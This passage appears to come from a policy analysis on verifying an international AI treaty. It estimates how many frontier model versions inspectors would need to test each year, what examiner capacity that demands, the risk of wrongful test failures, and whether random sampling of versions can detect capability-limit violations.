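The burden of testing depends on how many versions appear. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI alone produced seven that examiners might have wanted to test: GPT-5.5, its Pro setting, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-6 Astra. That is about fourteen a year, not counting minor updates. A rule based only on hashes would miss Pro because it is a setting of GPT-5.5.

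Examiners can't safely skip the secondary models either. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in its line that OpenAI treated this way.

If ten developers released versions at OpenAI's rate, a treaty body would have to run about 140 tests a year. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per evaluation, that would keep three to six teams busy all year. METR lists eight published evaluation reports, covering nine models, in the eight months from August 2024 to early April 2025, and a treaty body would need roughly ten times that output. A few governments could afford this, but finding enough skilled examiners may be harder than finding the money.

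Frequent testing also makes wrongful failures more likely. With fourteen 100-task tests a year, a state whose models are all at half the limit has an 84% chance of failing at least one test. The 400-task test almost removes that risk but needs four times as many tasks, and under re-execution or cryptographic proof every test would need new tasks.

Inspectors can reduce their work by testing a random sample of versions. Suppose a state releases fourteen versions in a year and inspectors choose four at random. If only one version exceeds the limit, they have a 29% chance of choosing it. If the sixth version and every later one exceed the limit, the chance that they miss all nine is only 0.5%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a lasting rise in ability, which is the more likely pattern because developers seldom make their models weaker, but poor at detecting a single dangerous release.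 Inspectors may also find a violation months after the state began using the model.

A sensible compromise would be to test every newly trained model before release, along with any version that gets a larger computing budget or has had more fine-tuning than the pass allows. Inspectors could then test a random sample of the others. The state would have to keep a copy of every logged version until that year's sampling was over, and the treaty should count a missing copy as a failed test.
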